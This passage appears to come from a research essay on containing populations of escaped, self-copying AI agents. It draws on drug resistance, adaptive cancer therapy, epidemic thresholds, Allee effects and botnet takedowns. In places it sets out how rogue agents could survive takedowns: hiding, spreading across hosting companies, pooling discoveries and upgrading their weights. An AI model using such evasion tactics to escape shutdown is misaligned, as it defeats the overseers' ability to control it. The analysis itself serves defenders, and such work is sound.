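Takedowns can only select among agents that already differ. If every agent runs the same files in the same way, a takedown that works on one should work on nearly all of them, and any survivors are just lucky. The experiments with *Pseudomonas fluorescens* also compared populations of equal size, and antibiotics wiped out fewer of the populations that the researchers had made more diverse.

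Selection may push rogue agents towards uniformity, since it favoured more exact copying in Hintze's experiments. If a lineage spread by copying itself exactly, every copy would share any weakness that defenders found.

Early action is more likely to come before any agent is protected. If a population grows from a single agent without losses, and one new copy in a million is protected, the chance that it contains any protected agents is 0.1% at 1,000 agents, about 10% at 100,000 and 63% at a million. Luria and Delbrück showed that the resistant share of a growing culture also increases with time. By their formula, a population that has just grown to 100,000 has about one protected agent on average, compared with ten in the rescue example, which assumed that the population had been large for hundreds of generations.

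This is a good reason to act early, but it has limits. A population might start from several releases by different people, each with their own settings and hosting companies, so it would be varied from the first day. If the original agent had a good way to hide, all its exact copies would have it too. Agents could also create differences on purpose. An agent that expected a takedown might place each copy with a different hosting company, so that no single action could reach them all.

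### What protection costs

Protective traits could also slow an agent's spread. An agent that avoids large hosting companies has fewer places to go, and one that stays inactive for a month makes no copies that month. When takedowns stop, ordinary agents should therefore multiply faster than hidden ones. Some doctors use a similar effect against cancer, trying to keep treatable cells alive so that they compete with resistant ones.

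How much this helps depends on how much hiding slows copying. After the first takedown in the earlier example, 34% of agents are hidden. If hiding reduces copying by 10% per generation, the hidden share returns to 1% in about 37 generations. If it reduces copying by only 1%, that takes about 390 generations, or 16 days at one generation an hour, so weekly takedowns would keep pushing the hidden share up.

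Protection may carry no disadvantage before it is needed. Luria and Delbrück's resistant bacteria grew as fast as the ordinary ones when there was no virus around. Orr and Unckless calculate how often existing variants rescue a population of 10,000 that declines by 1% a generation, if the protected variant grows by 2%. If protection was a 1% disadvantage before the change, they rescue the population about 2% of the time. If it had no effect before the change, the figure is about 11%, because variants with no disadvantage can become much more common by chance. AI agents that use a different hosting company could easily be at no disadvantage.

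Defenders could make escape rarer by using two methods that miss different agents. If 1% of agents evade each method, and evading one makes an agent no more likely to evade the other, only one in 10,000 evades both. But a second method helps less if many agents already evade it, as may have happened with malaria tests. Rapid tests for the protein HRP2 also react to a similar protein, HRP3, so a parasite that has lost only HRP2 can still test positive. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* suggests that the loss of HRP3 was already frequent in Ethiopia, so many parasites would have needed to lose only HRP2 to escape the test. Both losses are much rarer in countries of West and Central Africa where malaria spreads more intensely. Before relying on a second method, defenders would need to check how many agents already evade it.

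## Aggressive treatment against containment in medicine

Doctors have long disagreed about how aggressively to treat infections and cancers that can adapt. Paul Ehrlich, a founder of modern drug treatment, advised them in 1913 to hit hard and early, and many treatments still aim to clear an infection as fast as possible. In the 2010s, a group of evolutionary biologists argued that aggressive treatment can spread the resistance doctors want to prevent, and that it is sometimes better to contain an infection or tumour than to try to destroy it. Both sides can cite experiments and patient data, but no such evidence exists for rogue AI populations.

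### Several drugs at once

The argument for aggressive treatment is that it reduces the supply of resistant variants. A population of $N$ pathogens produces about $Nu$ resistant ones per generation, where $u$ is the chance that a new copy resists the drug. Killing pathogens quickly reduces this number by lowering $N$, and adding a second drug can reduce it far more. If no single change protects against both drugs, and the two changes arise independently, a copy acquires both at once with probability $u^2$, so the expected number of fully resistant pathogens falls from $Nu$ to $Nu^2$.

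HIV shows how large the difference can be. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* gives a mutation rate of about 3 in 100,000 per letter of the virus's genome per generation, and estimates that the virus infects about 100 million cells a day in a chronically infected patient. The table assumes that, for each drug, changing one particular letter makes the virus resistant.

| Drugs taken together | New viruses that resist all of them |
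|---|---|
| One | about 3,000 a day |
| Two | about one every 11 days |
| Three | about one every 1,000 years |

These figures are on the high side, since not every change to the right letter would give resistance, but the history of HIV treatment follows the same pattern. When patients took the first HIV drugs, resistance evolved in nearly all of them within six months, according to *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*. Doctors began to use three drugs together in 1995. Each was meant to be strong enough to shrink the viral population by itself, so a virus that resisted one would still decline under the other two. *The clarifying role of time series data* estimates that the chance of a patient's virus evolving resistance in a year of treatment fell from over 80% in the early 1990s to under 10% in the early 2010s.

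Better drugs also changed how resistance spread. Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016), in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*, examined 6,717 viral sequences from patients treated between 1989 and 2013. Under the more effective treatments, a single resistant variant was more likely to spread alone, instead of several spreading together. This would be expected if treatment had made useful variants rare, so that the virus's adaptation was limited more by the supply of mutations.

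The drop from $Nu$ to $Nu^2$ is a best case, in which all the drugs reach the whole population at the same time. Pennings, Kryazhimskiy and Wakeley (2014), in *Loss and Recovery of Genetic Diversity in Adapting Populations of HIV*, followed the virus within individual patients and found that it usually acquired resistance mutations one at a time. That would hardly be possible if every drug worked fully on every virus. But drugs may not reach all tissues equally well, and patients miss doses. Where only one drug is active, a virus needs only one mutation to grow, and its descendants can acquire the next one later.

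Combinations have had mixed success elsewhere. A model in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* predicts that two drugs given together would control most patients' cancers for a long time, but only if no single mutation defeats both, and that giving them one after the other would work much less well. In practice, combinations of cancer drugs have usually been only slightly better than single drugs, according to *Lessons from oncology* (Huijben, Boampong and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that the large human genome may give cancer cells more ways to adapt. It also reports that in a three-year field study in Mexico, alternating insecticides over time or between places had little benefit over using a single one.

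### Competitive release

*The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy* (Read, Day and Huijben, 2011) accepts that killing pathogens quickly reduces the number of new resistant ones, but argues that it can help the resistant pathogens that are already there. Strains of malaria in the same patient compete, probably for red blood cells, and the immune response that one strain provokes can hold back another. A drug that kills the susceptible strains removes this competition, so the resistant strain can then multiply, which biologists call competitive release.

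In competitive release, each resistant pathogen leaves more descendants than it would have without treatment. This is a separate problem from a takedown raising the share of hidden agents, which happens even if the hidden agents gain nothing from the removal of the others.

Read and colleagues illustrate this with laboratory mice, which they infected with a million drug-sensitive malaria parasites and either a million or ten resistant ones. In untreated mice, the sensitive strain suppressed the resistant one. When the resistant strain started with ten parasites, it produced almost none of the forms that mosquitoes pick up. Four daily doses of the drug pyrimethamine removed the sensitive parasites, and the resistant ones took over. The resistant strain rebounded most in the mice that had started with only ten resistant parasites. By the same reasoning, a resistant strain that made up less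 than 1% of an infection could become more than 100 times as successful at spreading to other hosts.

Gentler treatment can avoid some of this. *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* (Huijben, Bell and colleagues, 2013) found in later mouse experiments that less aggressive treatment cut the probability of passing on resistant malaria more than 150-fold without making the mice sicker.

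Aggressive treatment can't prevent resistance mutations that happened before it began, and a larger parasite population is more likely to contain one already. A malaria patient may carry a trillion parasites when treatment starts, and Read and colleagues estimate that at least $10^{20}$ parasites a year could encounter a new drug. They think it plausible that, for most drugs not yet invented, at least one of these parasites is already resistant.

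They do support combinations of drugs. They cite a World Health Organization example in which a parasite has a $10^{-12}$ chance of resisting one drug and a $10^{-24}$ chance of resisting two unrelated ones. On those figures, about 100 million of $10^{20}$ parasites would resist the first drug, but there would be only a one in 10,000 chance that any resisted both.

Read and colleagues also accept that aggressive treatment is probably right for HIV, because the virus mutates so fast that new resistance is a major threat to each patient. But in tuberculosis, up to 99% of patients with drug-resistant infections caught them from someone else. Read and colleagues suggest that doctors might treat a disease aggressively until resistance appears in a region and then switch to gentler treatment, though it may be too late by the time anyone detects the resistance.

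### Why a middling dose can be worst

Five years later, two of the three turned the argument into a general model. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, write the chance that resistance takes hold in a patient as

$$P = 1 - e^{-(D+S)}$$

$D$ is the hazard from resistant types that arise during treatment. It is the rate at which they arise multiplied by each one's chance of avoiding early extinction, added up over the whole treatment. $S$ is the hazard from the $n$ resistant pathogens present at the start. If each has a chance $\pi$ of avoiding extinction, $S = -n\ln(1-\pi)$. A higher dose reduces the number of new resistant types but raises $\pi$, because it removes the resistant pathogens' competitors.

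An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the outcome depends on $n$. Suppose harsh treatment allows an average of 0.2 new resistant types, each with a 20% chance of lasting. Gentle treatment allows 20, but competition leaves each with only a 2% chance. On average, 0.04 resistant types would last under harsh treatment and 0.4 under gentle treatment.

| Treatment | Risk of resistance if none exists at the start | Risk if ten resistant pathogens exist |
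|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 4% | 90% |
| Gentle | 33% | 45% |

Harsh treatment is much better in the first case and much worse in the second.

Day and Read find that the risk of resistance is highest at intermediate doses. Without the drug, competition holds the resistant types back, and an extreme dose would kill even them. An intermediate dose removes their competitors but spares them. Doctors can use only doses that are both effective and safe, and the best choice is either the lowest or the highest dose in that range. Usual practice may be worse than either, because doctors tend to give more than the minimum, to be sure that treatment works, but less than the maximum, to avoid side effects.

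Their simulations compare two cases that differ only in how much of the drug the resistant strain can withstand. The highest safe dose is best if it also suppresses that strain; otherwise, the lowest effective dose is best. In the second case, high doses led to fewer but very large outbreaks of resistance, while low doses led to more outbreaks that were mostly too small to matter to the patient.

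The conclusion changes if treatment itself makes mutations more common. Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment*, model this case and find that an intermediate dose gives the best chance of a cure.

### Containment in bacteria

Under containment, the most extreme form of gentle treatment, doctors would keep as many susceptible pathogens alive as the patient can safely tolerate, and use drugs only to stop the total number of pathogens from rising further. According to the mathematical analysis in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* (Hansen, Woods and Read, 2017), this can more than double the time before treatment fails, even if resistant pathogens grow as well as susceptible ones when there is no drug.

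Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020), in *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria*, tested the idea with *E. coli* in small vessels. One vessel held a low density of bacteria resistant to the antibiotic doxycycline. Another held the same density of resistant bacteria plus enough susceptible ones to bring the total to a chosen limit. A computer added antibiotic to the mixed vessel whenever its density rose above the limit, and gave the other vessel the same doses. Any difference in how long the two stayed below the limit was therefore due to the susceptible bacteria, not the drug.

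With the limit set high, the mixed populations began with about nine susceptible bacteria for each resistant one. They stayed below the limit for the whole experiment, more than 18 hours, in every run but one, while the resistant bacteria on their own passed it in 6 to 9 hours. When the researchers halved the limit, both kinds of population passed it at about the same time, because the bacteria hardly competed at the lower density. The resistant bacteria on their own took 5 to 8 hours.

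Even when containment worked, it only delayed the resistant bacteria, which made up most of the mixed population by the end. Mutations were too rare to matter over such a short period, so the experiment could not show the main danger of containment, which is that susceptible bacteria become resistant themselves. Hansen and colleagues add that for some infections, such as bacterial meningitis, no number of bacteria is acceptable.

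### Adaptive therapy for prostate cancer

Cancer doctors have tried a form of containment in patients. In adaptive therapy, they pause a drug while many susceptible cancer cells are still alive, let the tumour grow back, and then resume treatment. They expect the susceptible cells to outgrow the resistant ones during each pause, because resistance is usually a disadvantage when the drug is absent.

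*Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first 11 patients in a small trial of the drug abiraterone. The doctors tracked how much cancer was present by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood. They stopped the drug when PSA had fallen by half and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level. Only one patient's cancer had progressed on scans by the time of the report. The researchers calculated that the median time to progression would be at least 27 months, compared with 16.5 months in an earlier trial of continuous treatment. On average, the patients had received 47% of the standard dose.

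By 2022 the trial had 17 patients. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) compares them with 16 others who had chosen continuous treatment at the same hospital.

| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
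| Patients without progression at the cutoff | 4 | 0 |

The researchers then fitted a model of competing cells to the patients' PSA records. It suggested that susceptible cells suppressed resistant ones about six times as strongly as the reverse. The team had assumed a factor of two when designing the trial. At the higher ratio, resistant cells should decline during every pause, and well-timed treatment might work indefinitely. According to the model, most of the failures were due to overtreatment, since some patients stayed on the drug for weeks or months longer than necessary while they waited for scans. But the model assumes that the strength of competition was the same in every patient, which Zhang and colleagues say is almost certainly wrong.

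The large differences in the table may also be partly due to how the groups formed, because patients were not randomly assigned to them. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, pointed out that the 2017 report did not include several blood measurements that predict how patients do on abiraterone. The trial also admitted only patients whose PSA had already fallen by more than half on the drug, while the larger trial used for comparison did not have this restriction. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Mistry*, agreed that both comparison groups were imperfect. They showed that their own two groups were similar in tumour grade, initial PSA and where the cancer had spread, but one of the blood measurements was not routinely available for the continuous group.

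SWOG 9346, an earlier and much larger trial of pausing treatment, compared intermittent with continuous hormone treatment, and after a median follow-up of 9.8 years neither had proved superior. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the eight months of continuous treatment before the first pause, which in their model kills nearly all the susceptible cells. That explanation fits their theory, but they proposed it after the results were known.

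A randomised trial, *ANZadapt*, should give a better answer. It set out to recruit 84 patients in Australia and New Zealand and assign them to adaptive or continuous treatment. ANZUP, the cancer trials group running it, lists it as in follow-up, with no results posted. Early results from another trial, A-DREAM, came out in 2026. *Survivorship Challenges in Metastatic Prostate Cancer in the Era of Prolonged Survival* reports that 41% of its patients were still off treatment, with normal testosterone levels, at 18 months. But these patients paused treatment only after a long course had produced a deep response, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of keeping a large population of susceptible cells alive.

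### Would rogue agents compete?

In medicine, the choice between aggressive treatment and containment depends on whether resistant types already exist, whether susceptible types limit their growth, and whether treatment can eliminate the whole population. Applying any of this to rogue AI is an analogy, since nobody has tested containment on self-copying agents.

Competition is the most doubtful of the three. Agents compete only if something they need is scarce. Suppose 10,000 machines are within reach, and 9,900 ordinary agents and 100 hidden ones occupy all of them. The hidden agents can't multiply until a takedown of the ordinary ones frees some machines. If a million machines were within reach, the hidden agents could already multiply freely, and the takedown would not speed their growth. Agents that need graphics processors to run their own weights may be closer to the first case, and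 agents made of a few text files are probably closer to the second.

Ordinary agents might hold hidden ones back in another way, much as one malaria strain provokes an immune response that harms another. If careless agents keep breaking into servers through the same flaw, companies will fix it, and the hidden agents won't be able to use it either. But defenders could get the flaw fixed without leaving the careless agents running.

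Containment would also require a large population. In the bacterial experiment, susceptible cells helped only near the higher limit. A few hundred agents with plenty of machines to choose from would hardly compete, so defenders who hold a population at that size would gain almost nothing by sparing ordinary agents and would risk little competitive release by removing them. In Day and Read's terms, harsher takedowns would then reduce the number of new resistant types without raising $\pi$, so they would be better even if some agents were already resistant.

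Tolerating rogue agents would have drawbacks that tolerating a tumour does not. A cancer patient has agreed to the treatment, but the people whom rogue agents would defraud or attack would not have agreed to the policy. Agents, unlike cancer cells, can plan, so they could use a pause to study the defences and test ways round them. Doctors can use PSA levels to decide when to resume treatment, but defenders have no comparable measure for a population that includes agents they can't detect.

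Doctors treating cancer have a further advantage, as Huijben and colleagues point out, because resistance evolves separately in each patient. A drug that fails in one patient can still work in the next. Pesticide resistance builds up across the whole pest population, so a chemical can become useless to everyone. Rogue agents would probably be more like pests in this respect, because an agent that survived a takedown could publish its method for others to copy.

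Combination therapy looks more useful to defenders than containment. If a text-file agent's model provider, hosting company and payment service all cut it off on the same day, it would need three solutions at once, whereas it could find them one at a time if the cutoffs came a month apart. But a single change, such as moving to an openly downloadable model on a stolen machine, might defeat all three measures. Agents that shared their discoveries, as those on the message board did, would also acquire two changes far more often than $u^2$ implies.

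HIV treatment is also the closest medical precedent for keeping a population small over a long period. Doctors aim to hold the virus below a set level, such as 50 copies per millilitre of blood, for as long as the patient takes the drugs. The treatment works because a good drug combination can stop almost all viral replication, which cuts off the supply of new variants. If defenders held a rogue population at 100 agents but the survivors kept replacing every agent they lost, new variants could still arise through that replication.

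## Extinction thresholds and repeated re-seeding

A population holding steady at 100 agents has far more opportunities to adapt than one passing through 100 on its way to zero, though a defender who counts the agents only once can't tell the two apart. The steady population replaces every agent it loses, so it makes 100 new copies each generation for as long as it exists. Under the earlier assumptions, a useful variant establishes in it about once every 5,000 generations. If each agent instead leaves only 0.9 successors on average, the 100 agents and all their descendants will make about 900 more copies before the last one disappears, which is as many as the steady population makes in nine generations.

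As in Orr and Unckless's rescue model, a variant can save a shrinking population only if its carriers average more than one successor each. A 10% advantage can be enough for a variant to take over a steady population, but in a population that averages 0.9 successors per member, it raises the carriers' average only to 0.99, so the variant's lineage also dies out, though more slowly.

### How many copies one escape leaves

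Let $R$ be the average number of new agents that an agent starts before it fails or someone shuts it down. (Epidemiologists use the same number for the infections that one patient causes.) A single escaped agent leaves $R$ copies on average, those copies leave $R^2$ between them, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the total is finite:

$$R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{R}{1-R}$$

Each escape leads on average to one further copy at $R = 0.5$, nine at $R = 0.9$ and 99 at $R = 0.99$. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the same result but counts the first case, so an outbreak averages 10 cases at $R = 0.9$ and 1.1 at $R = 0.1$. Defenders get most of the benefit from lowering $R$ while it is still just below 1. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 prevents 90 copies per escape, and lowering it further to 0.5 prevents only eight more.

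Outcomes vary widely around these averages. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.9, about 41% of escaped agents leave no copies, while about one escape in 60 leads to a chain of at least 100 agents in total. A defender who uncovers a chain of 100 agents therefore can't conclude that $R$ is above 1.

An average $R$ below 1 can also be misleading if the agents differ. Suppose 99 agents have an $R$ of 0.8 and one has an $R$ of 1.5, which its copies inherit. The average is about 0.81, and the expected population falls to about 37 over six generations. Then it starts to grow, because by then nearly a third of the agents belong to the faster-growing lineage. To be confident of extinction, defenders need $R$ below 1 for every type of agent, including the types they have trouble finding.

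### Evolving past replacement

A lineage with $R$ below 1 can still save itself if one of its copies carries a change that lifts $R$ above 1 before the lineage dies out. Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003), in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, worked out how likely this is for an animal virus that has infected a person. In their model, the virus spreads poorly between people, so each introduction causes a short chain of infections. Each new infection has a small chance, $u$, of being with an evolved strain that spreads well. When $u$ is small, the chance that one introduction starts an epidemic is roughly

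$$\frac{R}{1-R} \times u \times \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the evolved strain avoids dying out while it is still rare.

Suppose one rogue agent copy in 100,000 carries a change that raises $R$ to 1.2. Under Haldane's equation, such a variant has a 31% chance of lasting.

| $R$ of the escaped agents | Further copies per escape | Chance that one escape leads to a growing lineage | Chance that at least one of 1,000 escapes does |
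|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 320,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 in 35,000 | 3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 in 3,300 | 26% |

None of these agents can sustain a population, yet the risk in the bottom row is nearly 100 times that in the top row. Antia and colleagues likewise found that the chance of an epidemic depends most strongly on the $R$ of the introduced strain. That chance rises roughly in proportion to $u$ and depends much less on the evolved strain's $R$. In the example, the risk would only triple if the evolved agent's $R$ were 1,000 instead of 1.2.

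The risk is much lower if a lineage needs two changes. Antia and colleagues find that it is then roughly proportional to $u^2$ and more sensitive to $R$. If the first change has no effect by itself, lowering $R$ from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the risk about 81-fold, compared with ninefold when one change is enough. If the first change instead raises $R$ from 0.9 to 0.99, the lineage would still die out without a second change, but carriers of the first leave 99 further copies on average instead of nine, so the second is 11 times as likely to follow.

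Conditions can also change $R$ without any evolution. Antia and colleagues warned that monkeypox would spread more easily as fewer people had immunity from smallpox vaccination. They expected its $R$ to stay below 1, but thought the longer chains of transmission could make it markedly more likely to evolve into a successful human disease. Similarly, cheaper server rental could raise the $R$ of rogue agents from 0.5 to 0.9. Defenders would see no lasting outbreak in either case, but the risk from each escape would be nine times higher.

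This assumes that useful changes are rare. If agents design their own changes and one copy in 1,000 carries a change that raises $R$ from 0.9 to 1.2, the chance that at least one of 1,000 escapes leads to a growing lineage is about 94%. Keeping $R$ below 1 would still help, but defenders would also need to prevent most escapes.

### New escapes keep the population going

If agents keep escaping, a population can persist even though its members don't replace themselves. With $L$ new escapes in each generation, its size settles at an average of

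$$\frac{L}{1-R}$$

Ten escapes per generation at $R = 0.9$ sustain a population of 100 agents, of which about 90 are copies made outside and ten are new arrivals. Counting the agents would not distinguish this population from 100 agents that replace themselves without new escapes. If the escapes stop, the first population shrinks to an average of less than one agent after 44 generations, while the self-replacing one continues.

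Stopping leaks also reduces the supply of variants. In the example, 90 copies are made outside in each generation, and each is a chance for a useful change to arise. All of these copies descend from escaped ones, so halving the number of escapes halves both the population and the number of chances. Lowering $R$ from 0.9 to 0.8 also halves the population, and it cuts the copies made outside from 90 per generation to 40.

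Biologists see the effect of repeated arrivals in invasive species. Many studies have found that alien species are more likely to establish when people introduce more individuals. According to *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, this finding is so common that some researchers treat it as the default expectation. *Pathogen evolution in the emergence of infectious disease outbreaks*, a tutorial that reproduces the model of Antia and colleagues in software, varies the number of people infected at the start from one to nine. The chance of an epidemic rises with each increase, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

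An agent may also be adapted before it escapes. *Reservoir population ecology, viral evolution and the risk of emerging infectious disease* models a virus whose human-adapted form already exists at low frequency in the animals that carry it, so a person could catch that form directly. For rogue AI, the much larger population of authorised agents corresponds to those animals. With the figures in the table and $R = 0.5$, evolution after escape produces an average of one variant that could grow per 100,000 escapes. If more than one in 100,000 escaping agents could already sustain themselves outside, they would be a larger threat than evolution after escape.

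That share could easily be higher for AI than for viruses. In the virus model, the human-adapted form stays rare because it spreads poorly among animals. But developers deliberately train AI agents to set up servers, recover from failures and work for days without help, and these skills also benefit an agent that escapes. Each new model could therefore raise the starting $R$ of the next escape, whatever defenders have done to the agents already outside.

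METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives some idea of how likely leaks are. It concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or make one withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. These would begin inside a company, where the developer can still cut off computing power, so they could lead to escapes but would not be escapes themselves.

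### When growth requires a minimum number

So far we have treated $R$ as the same whether there are ten agents or 10,000, but it could rise with the number of agents if they work together. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that pool their efforts to break into computers and start more agents there. If cooperation helps enough, a large group can grow where a small group of the same agents would die out.

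Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who showed with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. According to the review *The spread of non‐native species*, a population with a strong Allee effect shrinks when its density is below a critical level, even if conditions are otherwise favourable. The effect can stop a species from establishing after a few individuals travel far from the rest, according to the same review. A single escaped agent that needed partners could fail to establish for the same reason.

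In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a population of $N$ agents makes one joint attempt at a time to gain resources. The attempt succeeds with probability $p(N)$, and a success adds $\kappa$ new agents for each existing one. Between attempts, the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its agents because defenders remove them or they run out of money or computing power. The expected change in size per attempt is therefore

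$$N\,[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu]$$

The population breaks even when

$$p(N) = \frac{\mu}{\kappa}$$

which is the loss rate divided by the gain rate. If agents worked alone, their chance of success would not depend on $N$. Then the population would grow or shrink whatever its size, depending only on how capable each agent was.

To find the threshold, Crawley and Tanaka need to know how success depends on numbers. They treat an attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions, in which more agents can search further. Each extra step into the search multiplies the work, so returns diminish. The chance that an attempt fails is then

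$$1 - p(N) = \left(\frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{N}\right)^{\beta}(1-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the chance of success for a tested group of $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents, and $\beta$ measures how much extra agents help. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $\mu/\kappa$ and solving for $N$ gives the threshold:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

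In their example, a developer tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. The loss-to-gain ratio is 0.20 and $\beta$ is 0.035, so doubling the number of agents lowers the chance of failure only from 90% to about 88%. The threshold is $16 \times (0.90/0.80)^{1/0.035}$, or about 463 agents. The tested group would shrink, so the developer might conclude that the model was safe, but a group of 500 copies would be expected to grow.

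Defenders can raise this threshold substantially. If a success doubles the population, they could raise the ratio from 0.20 to 0.25 by removing 25% of the agents between attempts instead of 20%. They could also keep removing 20% and make each success add a fifth fewer agents. Either change raises the threshold to about 2,900. The table extends the example to a better model, whose groups of 16 succeed 15% of the time.

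| Loss-to-gain ratio | Threshold if 16 agents succeed 10% of the time | Threshold if they succeed 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 463 | 90 |
| 0.25 | about 2,900 | about 570 |
| 0.30 | about 21,000 | about 4,100 |

Here the better model cancels most of the benefit of raising the ratio from 0.20 to 0.25. If a new model's groups of 16 succeeded 20% of the time, they would break even at a ratio of 0.20, and any larger group would grow. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to re-estimate the threshold for every generation of models.

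The threshold is just as sensitive when defenders do less. Takedowns are part of the loss rate that sets it, so it would be risky to expect a population pushed below the threshold to die out without further intervention, as invasive-species managers hope a pest will (*Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*). Suppose defenders cut a population to 100 agents, well below the threshold of 463, and then relax so that the ratio falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The threshold drops to about 82, and the 100 survivors would be expected to grow in number.

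### How far to trust the threshold

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a "toy theory" and do not present its predictions as precise. It assumes that the agents divide up the search without duplicating work, that a success helps a large group in proportion to its size, and that machines never run short. It also assumes that defenders remove the same fraction of a large population as of a small one, although a large population might be easier to notice.

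The threshold depends on what is assumed about teamwork. If useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents, the threshold in the example rises from 463 to about 1,700. If a shared communication channel limits how much the group can do, the threshold is about 550, but with a slightly lower $\beta$ no population of any size would grow. If agents in large groups interfere with each other's work, growth is possible only between about 760 and 2,600 agents.

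The model also describes only the average outcome, so a population just below the threshold may grow even though it is expected to shrink. For example, if a success doubles the population, a group of 300 has nearly a one in five chance of succeeding at its next attempt, which would take it to about 540 even after losses.

There is very little data on $\beta$. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws, $\beta$ was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example, that range alone would move the threshold from about 1,800 agents to about 90. Neither this test nor their other one, on difficult web searches, measured whether agents could add to their own numbers. With only three points per curve, many other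 formulas would fit equally well.

Developers already run far larger groups than these. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If many agents escaped from such a group at once, their population could start well above a threshold that no single escaped agent could reach. Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which developers test gradually larger groups in controlled environments, estimate the threshold and keep the number of agents they deploy below it.

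If there is a threshold, it should make a shrinking population less likely to survive by adapting. Goldberg and Friedman (2021), in *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, simulated organisms that grow well only above a critical number and then face a sudden rise in deaths. Organisms that don't need each other can be saved by a mutant that arises at any time before the last of them dies, but in a cooperating population, the mutants have to become numerous before the population falls below the critical number. The higher that number, the less time they have, and if it is high enough, even a mutant that appears immediately comes too late. Goldberg and Friedman also found that "cheaters", which benefit from cooperation without contributing, make rescue even less likely.

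However, these mutants need partners as much as their ancestors did. A rogue agent could escape the threshold by finding a way to gain resources alone. Some agents in the Palisade tests did this, though only against deliberately easy targets. Agents that pool discoveries, as those on the message board did, could also keep the benefit of earlier cooperation after their numbers fall, since one survivor could carry the whole group's notes. The threshold probably matters most for agents that need several roles filled at once, such as breaking in, earning money and running models.

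### A few very capable agents

The case for tolerating a small population is weakest for an agent that is far better than people at hacking, persuasion or planning. Such an agent could hide on a handful of computers and wait for a chance to gain resources or human help. A takedown that removed 99.9% of its copies might achieve little, because any surviving copy could make the same plans. If governments responded by switching off other advanced AI systems, they could lose their best tools for finding it.

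One reply is that today's agents are not capable enough for this. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as described in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios says they would have to get better at long-term planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An agent confined to a few computers also has little computing power, and it can get more only by doing things defenders might notice. Defenders, meanwhile, can run many more copies of similarly capable AI systems.

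This reply is fairly convincing for 2026, but it weakens as models improve. METR's finding that agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment came before the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR already expected the limits it described to loosen. Defenders' advantage in computing power also helps only if they give their own AI systems enough freedom to act quickly.

A surviving agent can also become more capable without evolving, if its model's provider releases a better version or if it downloads newer weights itself. A hundred agents that were tolerable one year could be dangerous the next, even if defenders had kept their number constant and no useful variant had arisen. The same upgrade could raise $R$ above 1, or lower the number of agents that the group needs in order to grow. The number of agents that defenders tolerate would need to fall as models improve, and for a sufficiently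 capable agent it would be zero.

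## How botnets and attack services responded to takedowns

Nobody has yet had to cut back a rogue AI population, but police and security companies have been cutting back other unwanted software, mainly botnets and booters, since at least 2008. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers controlled by whoever infected them, usually through a few command servers. A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need no technical skill.

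Most of the botnets and attack services that researchers followed after a takedown came back, many within weeks. A population can recover in four ways. It can regrow from members that survived because they already had a protective trait. Its operators can redesign the software or move it out of reach. New services can replace the ones that closed. Or the population can regrow much as it was, because the takedown missed part of it or someone restarted it from a copy. The first two make the next takedown harder, but after the other two, the same method should work about as well as before. Telling the four apart requires data on the population from both before and after the takedown, which few studies have.

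### Booter seizures since 2018

Just before Christmas 2018, the FBI seized 15 domain names belonging to booters, taking seven of the services offline. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect using decoy servers, which attackers mistake for machines they can bounce traffic off, and the attack counts that booters publish to attract customers.

Police in several countries ran a larger campaign four years later. They seized the domains of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating, in December 2022, and the domains of 11 in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed both waves.

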